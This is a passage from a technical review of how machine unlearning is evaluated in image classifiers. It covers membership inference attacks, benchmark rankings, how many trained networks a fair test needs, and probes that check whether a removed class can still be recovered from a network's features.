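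Triantafillou and colleagues instead multiply a forgetting score by two ratios of the edited model's accuracy to the retrained model's, one for the retain set and one for the test set. In the SVHN example, the product of these ratios is 1.05, so Scissorhands' score would rise by 5%, whereas the average gap penalises it. An owner should report the four differences separately, with their signs, and use an average only as a rough guide.

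### Attacks designed for each image

The attacks in the SSD and Scissorhands papers are weak because they apply one rule to every image. Suppose a network gives an easy photograph a probability of 0.99 if it has unlearned the image and 0.95 if it never saw it. For a hard photograph, the figures are 0.40 and 0.10. An attacker could tell unlearned from unseen in every case with a threshold of 0.97 for the easy photograph and 0.25 for the hard one, but not with a single threshold for both.

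Hayes and colleagues built an attack that sets a separate rule for each image. They call it U-LiRA, a version for unlearning of the likelihood ratio attack. For one image, it works as follows:

1. Train many networks on data that includes the image, then unlearn it from each of them.
2. Train equally many networks on data without the image.
3. Record the probability $p$ that each network gives to the image's correct label, and convert it to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the values closer to a bell curve.
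4. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned networks and another to those from the networks that never saw the image.
5. Compute the same value for the network under test, and see which distribution makes it more likely.

If the two distributions have means of 2 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the tested network's value is 1.5, the attack gives a 73% probability that the network once trained on the image.

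To test it, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18s on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then ran unlearning on each network 40 times, each time to remove a different random set of 200 images from one class. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and a simple attack were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, one of them ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the simple attack scored 55%, U-LiRA would score 60% to 65%.

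The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a simple attack may be enough for choosing between methods, but it is not good evidence that data are safe.

Another of their experiments supports the worry that a model can forget too much. They trained a language model on random strings and then tried to remove the strings by further training on other data. The attack did worst after two passes. With more passes, the model became so bad at predicting the removed strings that they stood out again, and by the tenth pass the attack did as well as it had before unlearning. Scissorhands' repair stage, which has no natural stopping point, could overshoot in the same way.

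Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for removal. NegGrad+, a method that raises the forget loss while lowering the retain loss, made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images. Scissorhands' repair stage optimises the same kind of objective, although it also projects each step. SSD does no further training, so it avoids this particular risk.

Hayes and colleagues removed only part of a class, and neither the SSD nor the Scissorhands paper uses an attack of this kind. For the rocket class, training 128 original and 128 retrained networks at half an hour each would take more than five days on one graphics card. The forget set is always the same, so the same networks could be used for all 500 rocket images. The test should also include rocket photographs that no network trained on. If the attack separates edited from retrained networks just as well on those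 photographs, it has detected the edit rather than a memory of particular images.

U-LiRA can also fail because it assumes bell-shaped distributions. In a made-up example with a two-peaked distribution, it was right only 58% of the time, while an attack without that assumption was right nearly 80% of the time.

### How pruning and resetting methods rank

Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, compared 18 unlearning methods on five image datasets, using a ResNet-18 and a small Vision Transformer. They left out SSD and Scissorhands but included several relatives. Each method had to remove a random 10% of the training data from ten networks in each of nine combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, they sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups. The table shows how often some of them reached the best group:

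| Method | What it does | Closeness to retrained accuracy | Resistance to a simple membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients | Resets selected weights, then fine-tunes | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Fine-tuning | Trains on the retain set | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize | Prunes and resets weights, then fine-tunes | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SalUn | Trains selected weights on wrong labels | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
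| Fisher Forgetting | Adds noise to the weights | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Masked Small Gradients is the closest of these to Scissorhands, but it selects weights in almost the opposite way. It adds up gradients that lower the retain loss and raise the forget loss, then resets the weights where the total is smallest. Those are mostly weights that matter little to either set, or whose gradients on the two sets point in the same direction. Its success supports the general approach of resetting and repairing, but not the way Scissorhands chooses weights. Fisher Forgetting failed to produce ten usable networks in any of the nine combinations.

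The counts don't show how much accuracy Masked Small Gradients lost. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18, its test accuracy was 38%, compared with 55% for the retrained model and 54% for fine-tuning. At least one other method always beat it on both measures. Its resistance to attack is more convincing, because it also withstood U-LiRA on CIFAR-10.

The benchmark provides little evidence about removing whole classes. Its main accuracy measure divides forget accuracy by the retrained model's, which is impossible when that model scores zero. Cadet and colleagues also gave every method 300 trials to find its best settings and judged the trials partly by closeness to a retrained model, so an owner without one can't tune a method that way.

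The simple attack classified 10% of the removed images as training data for all ten retrained ResNet-18s, none of which had trained on those images. Random guessing would do this for only 0.1% of images. Some images are probably so typical that any network classifies them confidently. A positive result for one person's photograph is therefore not evidence that the network trained on it.

The 2023 NeurIPS competition set a task closer to a real deletion request. Its 1,121 teams had to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a network that predicts age from faces, in about a fifth of the time retraining would take. Triantafillou and colleagues scored the entries by estimating ε separately for each removed image, using the best attack they could find for it. Each increase of 0.5 in ε halved the image's contribution to the forgetting score.

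Several top entries beat SalUn and the other published methods. Most of these entries first damaged the network and then repaired it, as Scissorhands does. Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize, which pruned 99% of the weights, had the best forgetting score, but its score fell the most once accuracy was taken into account. It was by far the best when the organisers applied the methods to a second dataset without retuning them. Drastic pruning followed by training seems to make a network forget reliably but considerably less accurate.

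These results also have a built-in bias, as Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge. The teams developed their entries to do well on the competition's measure, while older methods were often developed for other purposes.

### Is retraining the right standard?

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) question whether training without the data is a well-defined target. They argue that the same weights can arise with or without a given training example.

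A training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch. Suppose an image that someone wants removed has a gradient of 0.2 for some weight, and two other images have gradients of 0.1 and 0.3. Training on the two others moves the weight exactly as far as training on the first. If a network's owner could find such substitutes for every step, and for all the weights at once, they could claim that the network was trained without the image when it was trained with it. Nobody could disprove the claim from the weights alone. Thudi and colleagues conclude that researchers need to redefine unlearning, for instance by restricting the training process so that such substitutes are harder to find.

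The objection is strong for single images but much weaker for a whole class. For example, one weight adds a constant to the score for "rocket". Its slope on an image is the probability the network gives to "rocket", minus 1 if the image is a rocket. The slope is therefore negative on every rocket and positive on every other image. No batch without rockets can copy a step that raises this weight, so nobody could plausibly claim that a network learned to recognise 81% of rockets without training on any.

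Some training run on the retain set might have produced the edited weights, but this doesn't show that ordinary retraining would be likely to produce them. For a deletion request, the model's owner should keep records of the data, code, random seeds and settings, because an inspector can check those but can't tell from the weights how the model was produced.

The standard also depends on how the owner would have retrained. Ginart and colleagues define deletion relative to a particular training procedure, so a different learning rate or stopping rule gives a different target. Foster and colleagues' retrained ResNet-18s were about three points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the original, and the retrained SVHN model fitted its own training data rather poorly. In both cases, a longer or better-tuned run could have changed the retrained model's results by more than the best unlearning methods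 differ from each other. The retraining procedure should therefore be the one the owner would use, and it should be fixed before anyone sees the edited network's results.

Matching a retrained model satisfies a deletion request, but it does not guarantee privacy for the people whose data remains. Ginart and colleagues note that even a system that published its entire dataset could support deletion, as long as it stopped publishing the deleted records.

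### When nobody can afford a retrained model

Unlearning is most useful for models that are too expensive to retrain, and for those there is nothing to compare the result with. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that researchers could test a method thoroughly once and then rely on it for later requests. This works only if the method behaves predictably on new forget sets. SSD doesn't, since the same settings cost a ResNet-18 two points of accuracy for "rocket" and 32 for "baby". Every edit therefore needs its own checks. For a whole class, several are possible without retraining:

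1. Use the targets that are known in advance. Forget accuracy should be zero, and accuracy on the other classes should be close to that of the original network with the removed class's score blocked.
2. Compare training images of the removed class with images of the same class that the network never saw. Hayes and colleagues describe an unlearning method, SCRUB, that uses this comparison to decide when to stop. Accuracy will be zero on both groups, so compare the losses instead, and measure how often an attack can tell the groups apart. With 100 images in each group, chance alone can easily produce an attack accuracy of 57%.
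3. Reuse an earlier retrained model if there is one. Foster and colleagues' retrained ResNet-18s had nearly the same accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, whichever class was missing. One retraining run can therefore give a rough target for retain accuracy in later requests, provided the classes are of similar size.
4. Train two small networks, one with the class and one without it, and apply the same unlearning method to the first. This shows whether the method sends the removed images to plausible classes, although a large network may behave differently.

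The second check can only detect whether the network has memorized particular photographs. A network that can still recognize rockets in general would pass, because it would respond the same way to rocket pictures from its training set and to new ones. All four checks also rely on the network's outputs, so blocking the class's score could let a network pass them without removing anything it learned.

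These checks are not enough for a subclass such as "sea", because the right forget accuracy is unknown. An edit that lowers accuracy equally on old and new sea images would pass the second check while removing far too much. An owner who can't retrain should report only what the tests measured, and not claim that a network edited to forget a subclass matches a retrained one.

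## How many trained models a fair test needs

Most published tests of unlearning methods start from a single trained network. Researchers run the method on it several times and report the average and spread of the results. Each run has its own unlearning seed, a number that fixes the method's random choices, such as the order of the images. All runs share one training seed, which fixed the network's starting weights and the order of its training images.

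Repeating SSD on one trained network shows almost no variation, because SSD makes no random choices apart from the way the original code groups images into batches. After removing rockets from CIFAR-100, Foster and colleagues reported accuracy on the other classes as 74.54% ± 0.00 for SSD and 72.83% ± 0.42 for the retrained models. These spreads are not comparable, because the 0.42 comes from separately trained networks and the 0.00 from repeated edits to one network. The 0.00 shows that the same edit gives the same result twice, but not how SSD would do on another network trained with the same code.

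Their random-removal test gives some indication of the missing variation. The forget set changed from run to run, and the standard deviation of retain accuracy was 3.36 points for SSD and 0.11 for the retrained models.

### Seventy-five networks instead of one

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, compared eleven unlearning runs on one network with one run on each of eleven networks. The two designs gave different results for the same method, especially for SSD and loss-free SSD. But the first design used only one network, which could have been unusual.

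Their revised study is much larger. For each dataset, they trained 75 ResNet-18s from scratch and ran each method on every network with ten unlearning seeds. They tested whole-class removal on five classes of CIFAR-100 and five of CIFAR-20, producing 750 edited networks per method and class. They measured accuracy on test images and kept α = 10 and λ = 1 for SSD throughout.

This design makes it possible to split the variance of a result $Z$, such as retain accuracy, into two parts:

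$$\operatorname{var}(Z) = \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}} .$$

The first part is the variance between trained networks, once the runs on each network have been averaged. The second is the variance between runs on the same network. With $I$ networks and $J$ runs on each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\operatorname{var}(\bar Z) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{IJ}.$$

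Extra runs on the same network reduce only the variance between runs. When the original SSD code removed CIFAR-20 subclasses, for example, the variance in retain accuracy averaged 22.7 between networks and 1.2 between runs on one network. Ten runs on one network would leave the average with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while one run on each of ten networks would reduce it to 1.5 points.

On average, testing only one network understates the variation in results. But runs vary more on some networks than on others, so a single network can give a wider spread than the true overall one. A wide published spread can therefore come from a test that missed the differences between networks.

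### How much SSD varies

When the original SSD code was used to remove a whole class, retain accuracy varied between trained networks with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points (a variance of about 120). An edit can hardly raise a network's retain accuracy, so most of this spread must come from networks that lost a great deal of it.

With the corrected code, retain accuracy had a variance of 93, a standard deviation of 9.6 points, and forget accuracy had a variance of about 455. Corrected loss-free SSD had a retain-accuracy variance of only 0.06, but its forget accuracy in subclass removal still had a variance of 44. Low variance in retain accuracy doesn't by itself make a method good, since an edit that changes almost nothing also leaves retain accuracy steady.

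These corrected figures come from the untuned α of 10, which is probably too high. SSD would probably vary less if the scores were exact and α were chosen for each network, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The variances also differed greatly between classes. For the original code on CIFAR-20 subclasses, the retain-accuracy variance of 22.7 is an average over five subclasses, with a standard deviation of 44.6 across them. Five variances can have that average and spread only if one exceeds 90 and the other four average 5 or less. SSD was therefore fairly predictable for four of the subclasses and erratic for the fifth.

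In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) found similar instability on faces. They trained ten ResNet-18s on PinsFaceRecognition and removed each of five people in turn, matching the original SSD code. Retain accuracy averaged 88.3% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, against 97.4% and 0.1 points for the retrained models. The Vision Transformer was steadier, averaging 97.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Foster and colleagues had found a loss of only 0.1 points on the same face collection, apparently with a single network. Differences in training may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

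Forget accuracy across the ten ResNet-18s averaged 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The spread can be that large around so low an average only if one network accounts for nearly all the remaining accuracy. That network must have averaged almost 20% over the five people, as would happen if one of the 50 edits had failed completely.

This variation makes some earlier results harder to interpret. The damage from removing "baby" may be due to the class, the particular network or both. A standard deviation of 11 points could also account for part of the disagreement between the SSD paper and the 2026 re-test.

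### Working out the number of networks

A 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Corrected SSD needs only one run per network, so the standard error is $\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}/I}$. For an interval of total width $W$, the number of networks is

$$I = \left(\frac{2\times 1.96}{W}\right)^2 \sigma^2_{\text{train}} .$$

The unrounded variance of retain accuracy for corrected SSD is 92.96. For an interval two points wide, the calculation is

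$$\left(\frac{2\times 1.96}{2}\right)^2 \times 92.96 \approx 357.1,$$

so the test needs 358 trained networks. At half an hour each, training them would take about seven and a half days on one graphics card. An interval one point wide would need four times as many. Even 75 networks leave an interval about 4.4 points wide.

Measuring forget accuracy with the same precision would take about 1,750 networks. For the retain accuracy of corrected loss-free SSD, the formula gives one network, but it takes at least two to show that the variance is so small.

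The formula assumes that the average roughly follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when most results are at 0% or 100% and a few are far from the rest. The average may also be far from any single network's result. When Andreou and colleagues used SSD to remove a random 0.1% of the face images from Vision Transformers, retain accuracy averaged 44.5% with a standard deviation of 45.6 points, so some networks must have kept nearly all their accuracy while others lost almost all of it.

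For whole-class removal, counting failures, such as networks that still recognise more than 1% of the removed class, is often more informative. If a fraction $f$ of networks fail, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ networks is $(1-f)^n$. At 95% confidence, ten networks with no failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 networks with no failures.

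### When extra unlearning runs help

Repeated runs are worthwhile for methods that make many random choices. The table gives the average variances in CIFAR-20 subclass removal:

| Method | Retain accuracy, between networks | Retain accuracy, between runs | Forget accuracy, between networks | Forget accuracy, between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 22.7 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| SSD, corrected | 0.6 | 0 | 295 | 0 |
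| Loss-free SSD, corrected | 0.1 | 0 | 43.6 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.05 | 0.04 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Training on random wrong labels | 0.04 | 0.07 | 7.2 | 43.4 |

For corrected SSD, a second run on the same network adds nothing. For training on wrong labels, most of the variance in forget accuracy comes from the runs, and a run takes much less time than training another network. If training takes time $c_{\text{train}}$ and an unlearning run with its evaluation takes $c_{\text{unlearn}}$, the cheapest number of runs per network is about

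$$J = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{train}}\;\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}\;\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}} .$$

Training a network took about 990 seconds, and a run on wrong labels took about 200 seconds, including three minutes of evaluation. With these times, the formula gives between five and six runs per network. With five runs each, about 61 networks are enough for an interval two points wide, and the test takes about 34 hours. One run each would require 195 networks and 64 hours for the same interval width.

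### For a researcher comparing methods

Training the networks takes the most compute, but several methods can share them. Triantafillou and colleagues tested how much sharing is acceptable when scoring the competition entries. The statistically correct design is to train new networks for every repetition, but reusing one pool of original networks gave similar scores and the same ranking. Starting every run from a single original network, as the competition had done, underestimated one of the top entries, the one with the least randomness of its own. They suggest that this network may have been an unlucky choice.

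Running every method on the same networks also allows two methods to be compared network by network. The relevant variance is then the variance of the differences between them, which is smaller if both methods do badly on the same networks. This doesn't help when comparing SSD with retraining, because retrained models hardly vary in accuracy. In the face test, the standard deviation was 7.4 points with or without subtracting the retrained model's accuracy.

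Ten networks are a reasonable pilot. Cadet and colleagues used ten and found that the same method, with the same settings and forget set, could perform differently from one network to the next. But a variance estimated from ten networks is rough. The true variance could plausibly be half the estimate or three times it, and the number of networks needed changes in proportion.

The networks used to choose α should not be used for the final test, or the result will look better than it would on a new network. The researcher should also keep the trained weights, not just the seeds. Lanyon and colleagues fixed the seeds but left on some graphics-card operations that can give slightly different results each time, so training again with the same seed may not reproduce the same network.

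Researchers should report each class separately and state whether the ± describes variation across trained networks, unlearning runs or classes. Testing more networks makes the estimate for one class more precise, but it doesn't show how the method will do on an untested class.

### For an operator with one deployed model

An operator needs to know what the edit did to one particular network, and a precise published average doesn't help much with that. Even if retain accuracy after SSD were known to average exactly 70%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points between networks, the operator's own network could easily end up at 55%.

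Measuring the edited network's accuracy directly takes far less computation than estimating the average over trained models. CIFAR-100 has 9,900 test images of the 99 remaining classes. If the network classifies 75% of them correctly in a single pass, the margin of error is less than one percentage point. The removed class has only 100 test images, so even if the network classifies none of them correctly, its true accuracy on that class could still be up to about 3%.

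The operator should test the exact network that will be used, and repeat the test whenever a newly trained version replaces it. A value of α that worked on last month's network may damage this month's, even if the code and data are the same. If no setting gives an acceptable result, training the original network again with a different seed makes little sense, because the same computing time could be used to train a network without the class.

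## Testing whether the class can still be found inside the network

Logit masking blocks a class's score without changing any weights. Every time the network runs, masking sets the class's logit, the raw score that the classifier turns into a probability, to minus infinity. In the re-test by Hatami and colleagues, masking came within a point of the retrained model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, so accuracy alone can't show that an edit removed anything. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the mask and get the class back in full.

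To find out what is left, a tester has to look at the network's features, the numbers that enter its final layer. A ResNet-18 produces 512 of them for each image. The final layer turns them into one score per class,

$$z_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c,$$

where $h$ is the list of features, $w_c$ is the class's row of weights and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. Masking leaves $h$ unchanged, so a masked network is a useful control. If it does well on a test, that test isn't measuring what is inside the network.

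Every test also needs the retrained model's result for comparison, because features learned from other classes may be enough to recognise rockets. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) studies federated learning, where several organisations train a model together. To account for this problem, it treats only accuracy above a reference network's as a sign of incomplete removal.

### Linear probes

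A linear probe is a new final layer trained on the edited network's features:

1. Freeze the network, pass labelled images of every class through it, including the removed one, and store the features.
2. Train a new final layer on those features with the original labels.
3. Measure its accuracy on new images of the removed class.
4. Repeat with the original network and a retrained model, using the same images and settings.

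Three 2026 studies ran such probes on ResNet-18s after removing one CIFAR-10 class: *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan), *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues), and a study by Habbati and colleagues. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the removed class. Every edited network in the table scored 0% on that class with its own final layer.

| Study | Original | Retrained | SSD | SalUn |
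|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | 98.2% | 45.1% | 70.2% | – |
| Gao and colleagues | 94.0% | 77.4% | – | 92.6% |
| Habbati and colleagues | – | 91.8% | – | 98.0% |

Both methods left the class easier to find than retraining did, by 25 points for SSD and by 6 to 15 for SalUn. The retrained models' scores range from 45% to 92%, so there is no fixed pass mark. The probes probably account for much of that range. Yong and colleagues trained theirs for only ten passes at a low learning rate, and a better-trained probe would probably detect the class more often.

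The SSD result may not hold when the scores are computed correctly. Yong and colleagues used α = 10 and still removed a CIFAR-10 class, which suggests their code had the batch-averaging error.

On CIFAR-100, the probe can recognise the removed class more often from the retrained model's features than from an unlearned model's. Gao and colleagues found that it recognised 85.2% of the class from the retrained model's features, 77.8% from SalUn's and 75.0% from the original network's. This may be because a network packs its own training images into tight clusters, and the retrained network never saw the removed class. The probe would then draw tight boundaries around the retained classes and assign doubtful images to the removed class, whose images are more spread out. Accuracy on the other classes fits this explanation, as it was about two points lower with the probe than with the retrained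 model's own final layer. Habbati and colleagues found the opposite order on CIFAR-100, 92.5% for SalUn and 87.4% for retraining, so it is unclear whether SalUn leaves more information about the class in the features than retraining does.

A badly damaged network can also do well on a probe. Yong and colleagues tested UNSIR, which damages the network with specially made noise and then repairs it. The probe found 54.2% of the removed class, closer to the result for the retrained model than SSD came, but accuracy on the other classes (retain accuracy) had fallen to 27.6%. Testers should therefore check retain accuracy before they run a probe. In the same study, SSD cut retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 96.9% to 64.1%, so its CIFAR-10 results are a better guide to how much of a removed class remains in a network that is still usable.

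### The selectivity score

Hatami and colleagues combine two probes into one score for each layer $\ell$:

$$\text{Selectivity}_\ell = \left(\text{AUC}^{\text{original}}_{\text{forget},\ell}-\text{AUC}^{\text{edited}}_{\text{forget},\ell}\right)-\left(\text{ACC}^{\text{original}}_{\text{retain},\ell}-\text{ACC}^{\text{edited}}_{\text{retain},\ell}\right).$$

One probe separates the removed class from everything else. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random image of the removed class above a random retained image, so guessing gives 0.5. The other probe classifies only the retained classes, and ACC is its accuracy. Selectivity is the drop in AUC minus the drop in ACC. If an edit lowers AUC from 0.99 to 0.90 and ACC from 0.88 to 0.86, selectivity is 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07.

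A similar probe can be a logistic regression fitted on 80% of the images and tested on the remaining 20%. Its inputs are the feature maps, each averaged over the image and then standardised. The two groups should have equal total weight because the retained images far outnumber the others.

Logit masking correctly scores exactly zero. But an edit that lowers both terms by ten points also scores zero despite its large effect, so it is better to report the two terms separately. The score also compares the edited network with the original rather than with a retrained one. A higher score is better only up to the score of the retrained model.

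Hatami and colleagues removed the cat and dog classes from a CNN-5 trained on CIFAR-10. Existing methods, including SSD and SalUn, showed weak, near-zero or negative selectivity, while their own method came closer to the retrained model. This result covers only one pair of classes on one small network.

### Recovering the class from five images, or from none

A probe needs many labelled images, but someone trying to bring a class back may have only a few images of it. For that case, Ha and colleagues proposed an attack that averages the features of those few images and uses the average to rebuild the class's row in the final layer. Habbati and colleagues use a simpler version that assigns each test image to the nearest class average.

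With five images of a CIFAR-10 class, that simpler version recognised 93.2% of the class in the SalUn model and 41.5% in the retrained model. SalUn had left the class almost as tightly clustered as before. On CIFAR-100, the SalUn and retrained models both scored 25.5%, barely above the 22.4% of an untrained network, while the original model scored 67.9%.

Another experiment in the same study gives reason to doubt that the CIFAR-100 result shows successful removal. Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the final layer and trained only the earlier layers on wrong labels. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%, but the five-image test recovered 59.0% of the class. A linear probe recovered about 92% of it after either edit, five points more than in the retrained model. SalUn had moved the class average, but the class was still easy to separate. A good result on the five-image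 test should therefore be checked with a probe.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, go further and recover classes without any images. Their audit feeds random vectors straight into the final layer. It keeps the vectors that the layer assigns most confidently to each retained class, relabels the least confident ones as the removed class, and trains the final layer on both groups. It can work because the least confident vectors, on average, may point in roughly the same direction as the removed class's features. The table gives average accuracy on the removed class for ResNet-18s:

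| Recovery from | Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five images | SalUn | 44.4% | 41.1% | 57.8% |
| Five images | Retrained | 10.5% | 39.6% | 4.2% |
| No images | SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| No images | Retrained | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

SalUn leaves a clear excess on CIFAR-10, even allowing for the 8.4% of the class that its networks still recognised before the attack. On CIFAR-100 it leaves little or none. The Tiny ImageNet results conflict. The retrained models scored 4.2% under the five-image attack, more likely because the attack failed than because their features lack the class, since the same models reached 39.4% with no images.

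Dehghani and colleagues also combine recovery and retain accuracy into a single score, subtract the retrained model's score for the same class, and report the largest difference across classes. This exaggerates the problem, because with ten classes, one difference can easily be above zero by chance. For SalUn on CIFAR-100 without images, the largest difference is positive, although average recovery is 11 points below the retrained model's.

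### Similarity to a retrained model, layer by layer

Comparing two separately trained networks feature by feature is as unreliable as comparing their weights, so centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between images instead. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' features for the same images, after subtracting each feature's average. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert}.$$

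Each entry of $XX^\top$ measures how similar two images are in the first network. CKA is 1 if both networks have the same similarities, up to an overall scale.

Yong and colleagues retrained ten models to see how much they differ from one another, and an eleventh as a check. On images of the removed CIFAR-10 class, average similarity to the ten was 0.580 for the original network, 0.603 for SSD and 0.800 for the eleventh retrained model. By this measure, SSD moved the network only about a tenth of the way from the original to a retrained model. On the retained images, SSD slightly reduced the network's similarity to the ten, from 0.916 to 0.897, compared with 0.926 for the eleventh.

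They also measured the direction in which the average features moved. On the retained images, the cosine between the shift from SSD and the shift from retraining was −0.34, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For the extra retrained model it was 0.54. SSD had therefore moved the features of the retained classes partly in the wrong direction, although accuracy on those classes was still 97.4%.

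Testers should look mainly at the last features, because there is little to detect in the first three of the ResNet-18's four blocks, where even the original network's similarity to a retrained model was around 0.9. SalUn's edits also act mostly on the last block. Habbati and colleagues found that, before any editing, the last two blocks and the final layer held about 92% of the squared gradient of the CIFAR-10 forget loss. The share was about 95% for retained images, so the concentration isn't specific to the class being removed.

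Hatami and colleagues plot the similarity between every pair of images from five classes in the CNN-5's last stage, after subtracting the retrained model's values. When frogs were the class to remove, they found that existing methods either kept frogs too distinct or distorted the retained classes. They also plotted trucks, which they treated as a class new to the network. This suggests that an owner who has no retrained model could make a rough comparison by running the same probe on several similar classes that the network never saw and checking whether the removed class is much easier to find. It may be somewhat easier to find even after a good edit, because the network has learned the simple shapes and textures of the removed class.

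### The bias and weights of the final layer

Lowering a class's bias lowers its score by the same amount on every image. When Hatami and colleagues lowered the frog bias in a CNN-5 by 5.5, accuracy on frogs dropped to about 19% while the other classes stayed at about 90%, even though the features did not change. A tester can detect this by comparing the bias before and after an edit. In the re-test, several methods had pushed the bias for cats well below zero.

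However, a low bias doesn't prove that an edit was superficial. The retrained network also has a strong bias shift for the missing class, because every training image pushes that class's score down. An edit can also be superficial without changing the bias. SSD can only shrink a bias towards zero, so it can't make one more negative, but it can suppress a class by shrinking that class's row of weights.

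The weights therefore need checking as well. Gao and colleagues measure how well a class's row points towards its average features:

$$\left\lVert \frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert}-\frac{\mu_c-\mu}{\lVert \mu_c-\mu\rVert}\right\rVert ,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the class's average and $\mu$ is the average over all classes. The value is 0 when the two directions agree and 2 when they are opposite. After unlearning, the retained classes stayed well aligned and the removed class did not. For SSD, the length of the row matters too, since a row shrunk almost to nothing has no useful direction.

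To see how much the final layer could do alone, Gao and colleagues ran SalUn's training on that layer and froze everything else, so the edited network's features were exactly those of the original. On CIFAR-10, this gave 0% accuracy on the removed class and 93.4% on the others, compared with 0% and 93.2% for ordinary SalUn.

### DAMP: removing a direction at every stage

Hatami and colleagues designed Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection (DAMP) to act on the features themselves. It divides the network into five stages and needs no gradient training of the network:

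1. For each stage $\ell$, average the inputs to the next layer separately for each class.
2. Find the weighted sum of the retained classes' averages that comes closest to the removed class's average, and subtract it. What is left is the part the other classes can't explain.
3. Scale that remainder to length 1 and call it $q_\ell$.
4. Train a probe to separate the removed class from the rest, and let $a_\ell$ be its accuracy on held-out images. Set the strength to $\rho_\ell=\max(0,\,2a_\ell-1)\times \ell/5$.
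5. Starting from the last stage, replace the next layer's weights $W$ with

$$W' = W\left(I-\rho_\ell\, q_\ell q_\ell^\top\right).$$

For example, suppose the retained averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the removed class's average is (3, 2, 4). Subtracting the parts that lie along the retained averages leaves (0, 0, 4), which is scaled to length 1 to give $q_\ell$ = (0, 0, 1). At full strength, the edit removes the next layer's response to the third input. If the probe is 95% accurate at stage 3, the strength is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the layer keeps 46% of its response to that input. The early stages get weaker edits because all classes share the features there. To remove several classes, DAMP finds one direction for each and projects out all of them.

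Forget accuracy was 0% on every benchmark. With one class removed from a ResNet-18, accuracy on the others stayed within about half a point of the retrained model's. Some other results were weaker:

| Network and removal | Original | Retrained | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, two CIFAR-10 classes | 84.6% | 88.0% | 83.9% |
| CNN-5, one Tiny ImageNet class | 54.9% | 54.9% | 50.4% |
| CNN-5, several Tiny ImageNet classes | 54.8% | 54.7% | 34.7% |

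The number of classes may explain the Tiny ImageNet results. The CNN-5 has only 128 features before its final layer, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. With that many retained averages, some weighted sum of them can normally reproduce any list of 128 numbers, so step 2 leaves nothing to remove. The class then has to be removed entirely through edits to earlier layers, which all classes share.

DAMP is also less automatic than the formula for its strength suggests. Hatami and colleagues raised the strengths by hand in some runs, including an increase of 3.0 for the Vision Transformer on Tiny ImageNet. A strength of 3 to 4 multiplies the layer's response to $q_\ell$ by −2 to −3. The layer then responds more strongly than before, in the opposite direction, which is suppression rather than removal.

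The tests favour DAMP to some extent, because its developers chose them. DAMP removes directions based on class averages, and linear probes are good at detecting such directions. It never changes a bias, so it passes the bias test by design. The developers also measured accuracy on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. DAMP and logit masking scored within 0.2 points of each other, so we can't learn anything about the features from that test. Neither Dehghani and colleagues nor Yong and colleagues included DAMP in their recovery tests.

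### Relearn time

Relearn time is the number of passes of further training an edited network needs to regain its old accuracy on the forget set. On CIFAR-10, Wu and Harandi found that Scissorhands needed more than 200 passes and SalUn needed 24. They removed random images rather than a class and gave no figure for a retrained model. A retrained model might need 20 passes or 300, so the longer time isn't necessarily better. The repair stage of Scissorhands can also overshoot, which could make the removed images harder to learn than if the network had never seen them.

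Yong and colleagues supply the missing comparison for SSD. They fine-tuned each network on five images of the removed class until it recognised at least 90% of that class's test images:

| Network | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
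| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD's networks relearned the class in fewer passes than any retrained model and lost much less accuracy on the other classes. Together with the probe and similarity results, this is good evidence that SSD left some information about the class in the networks in this setting.

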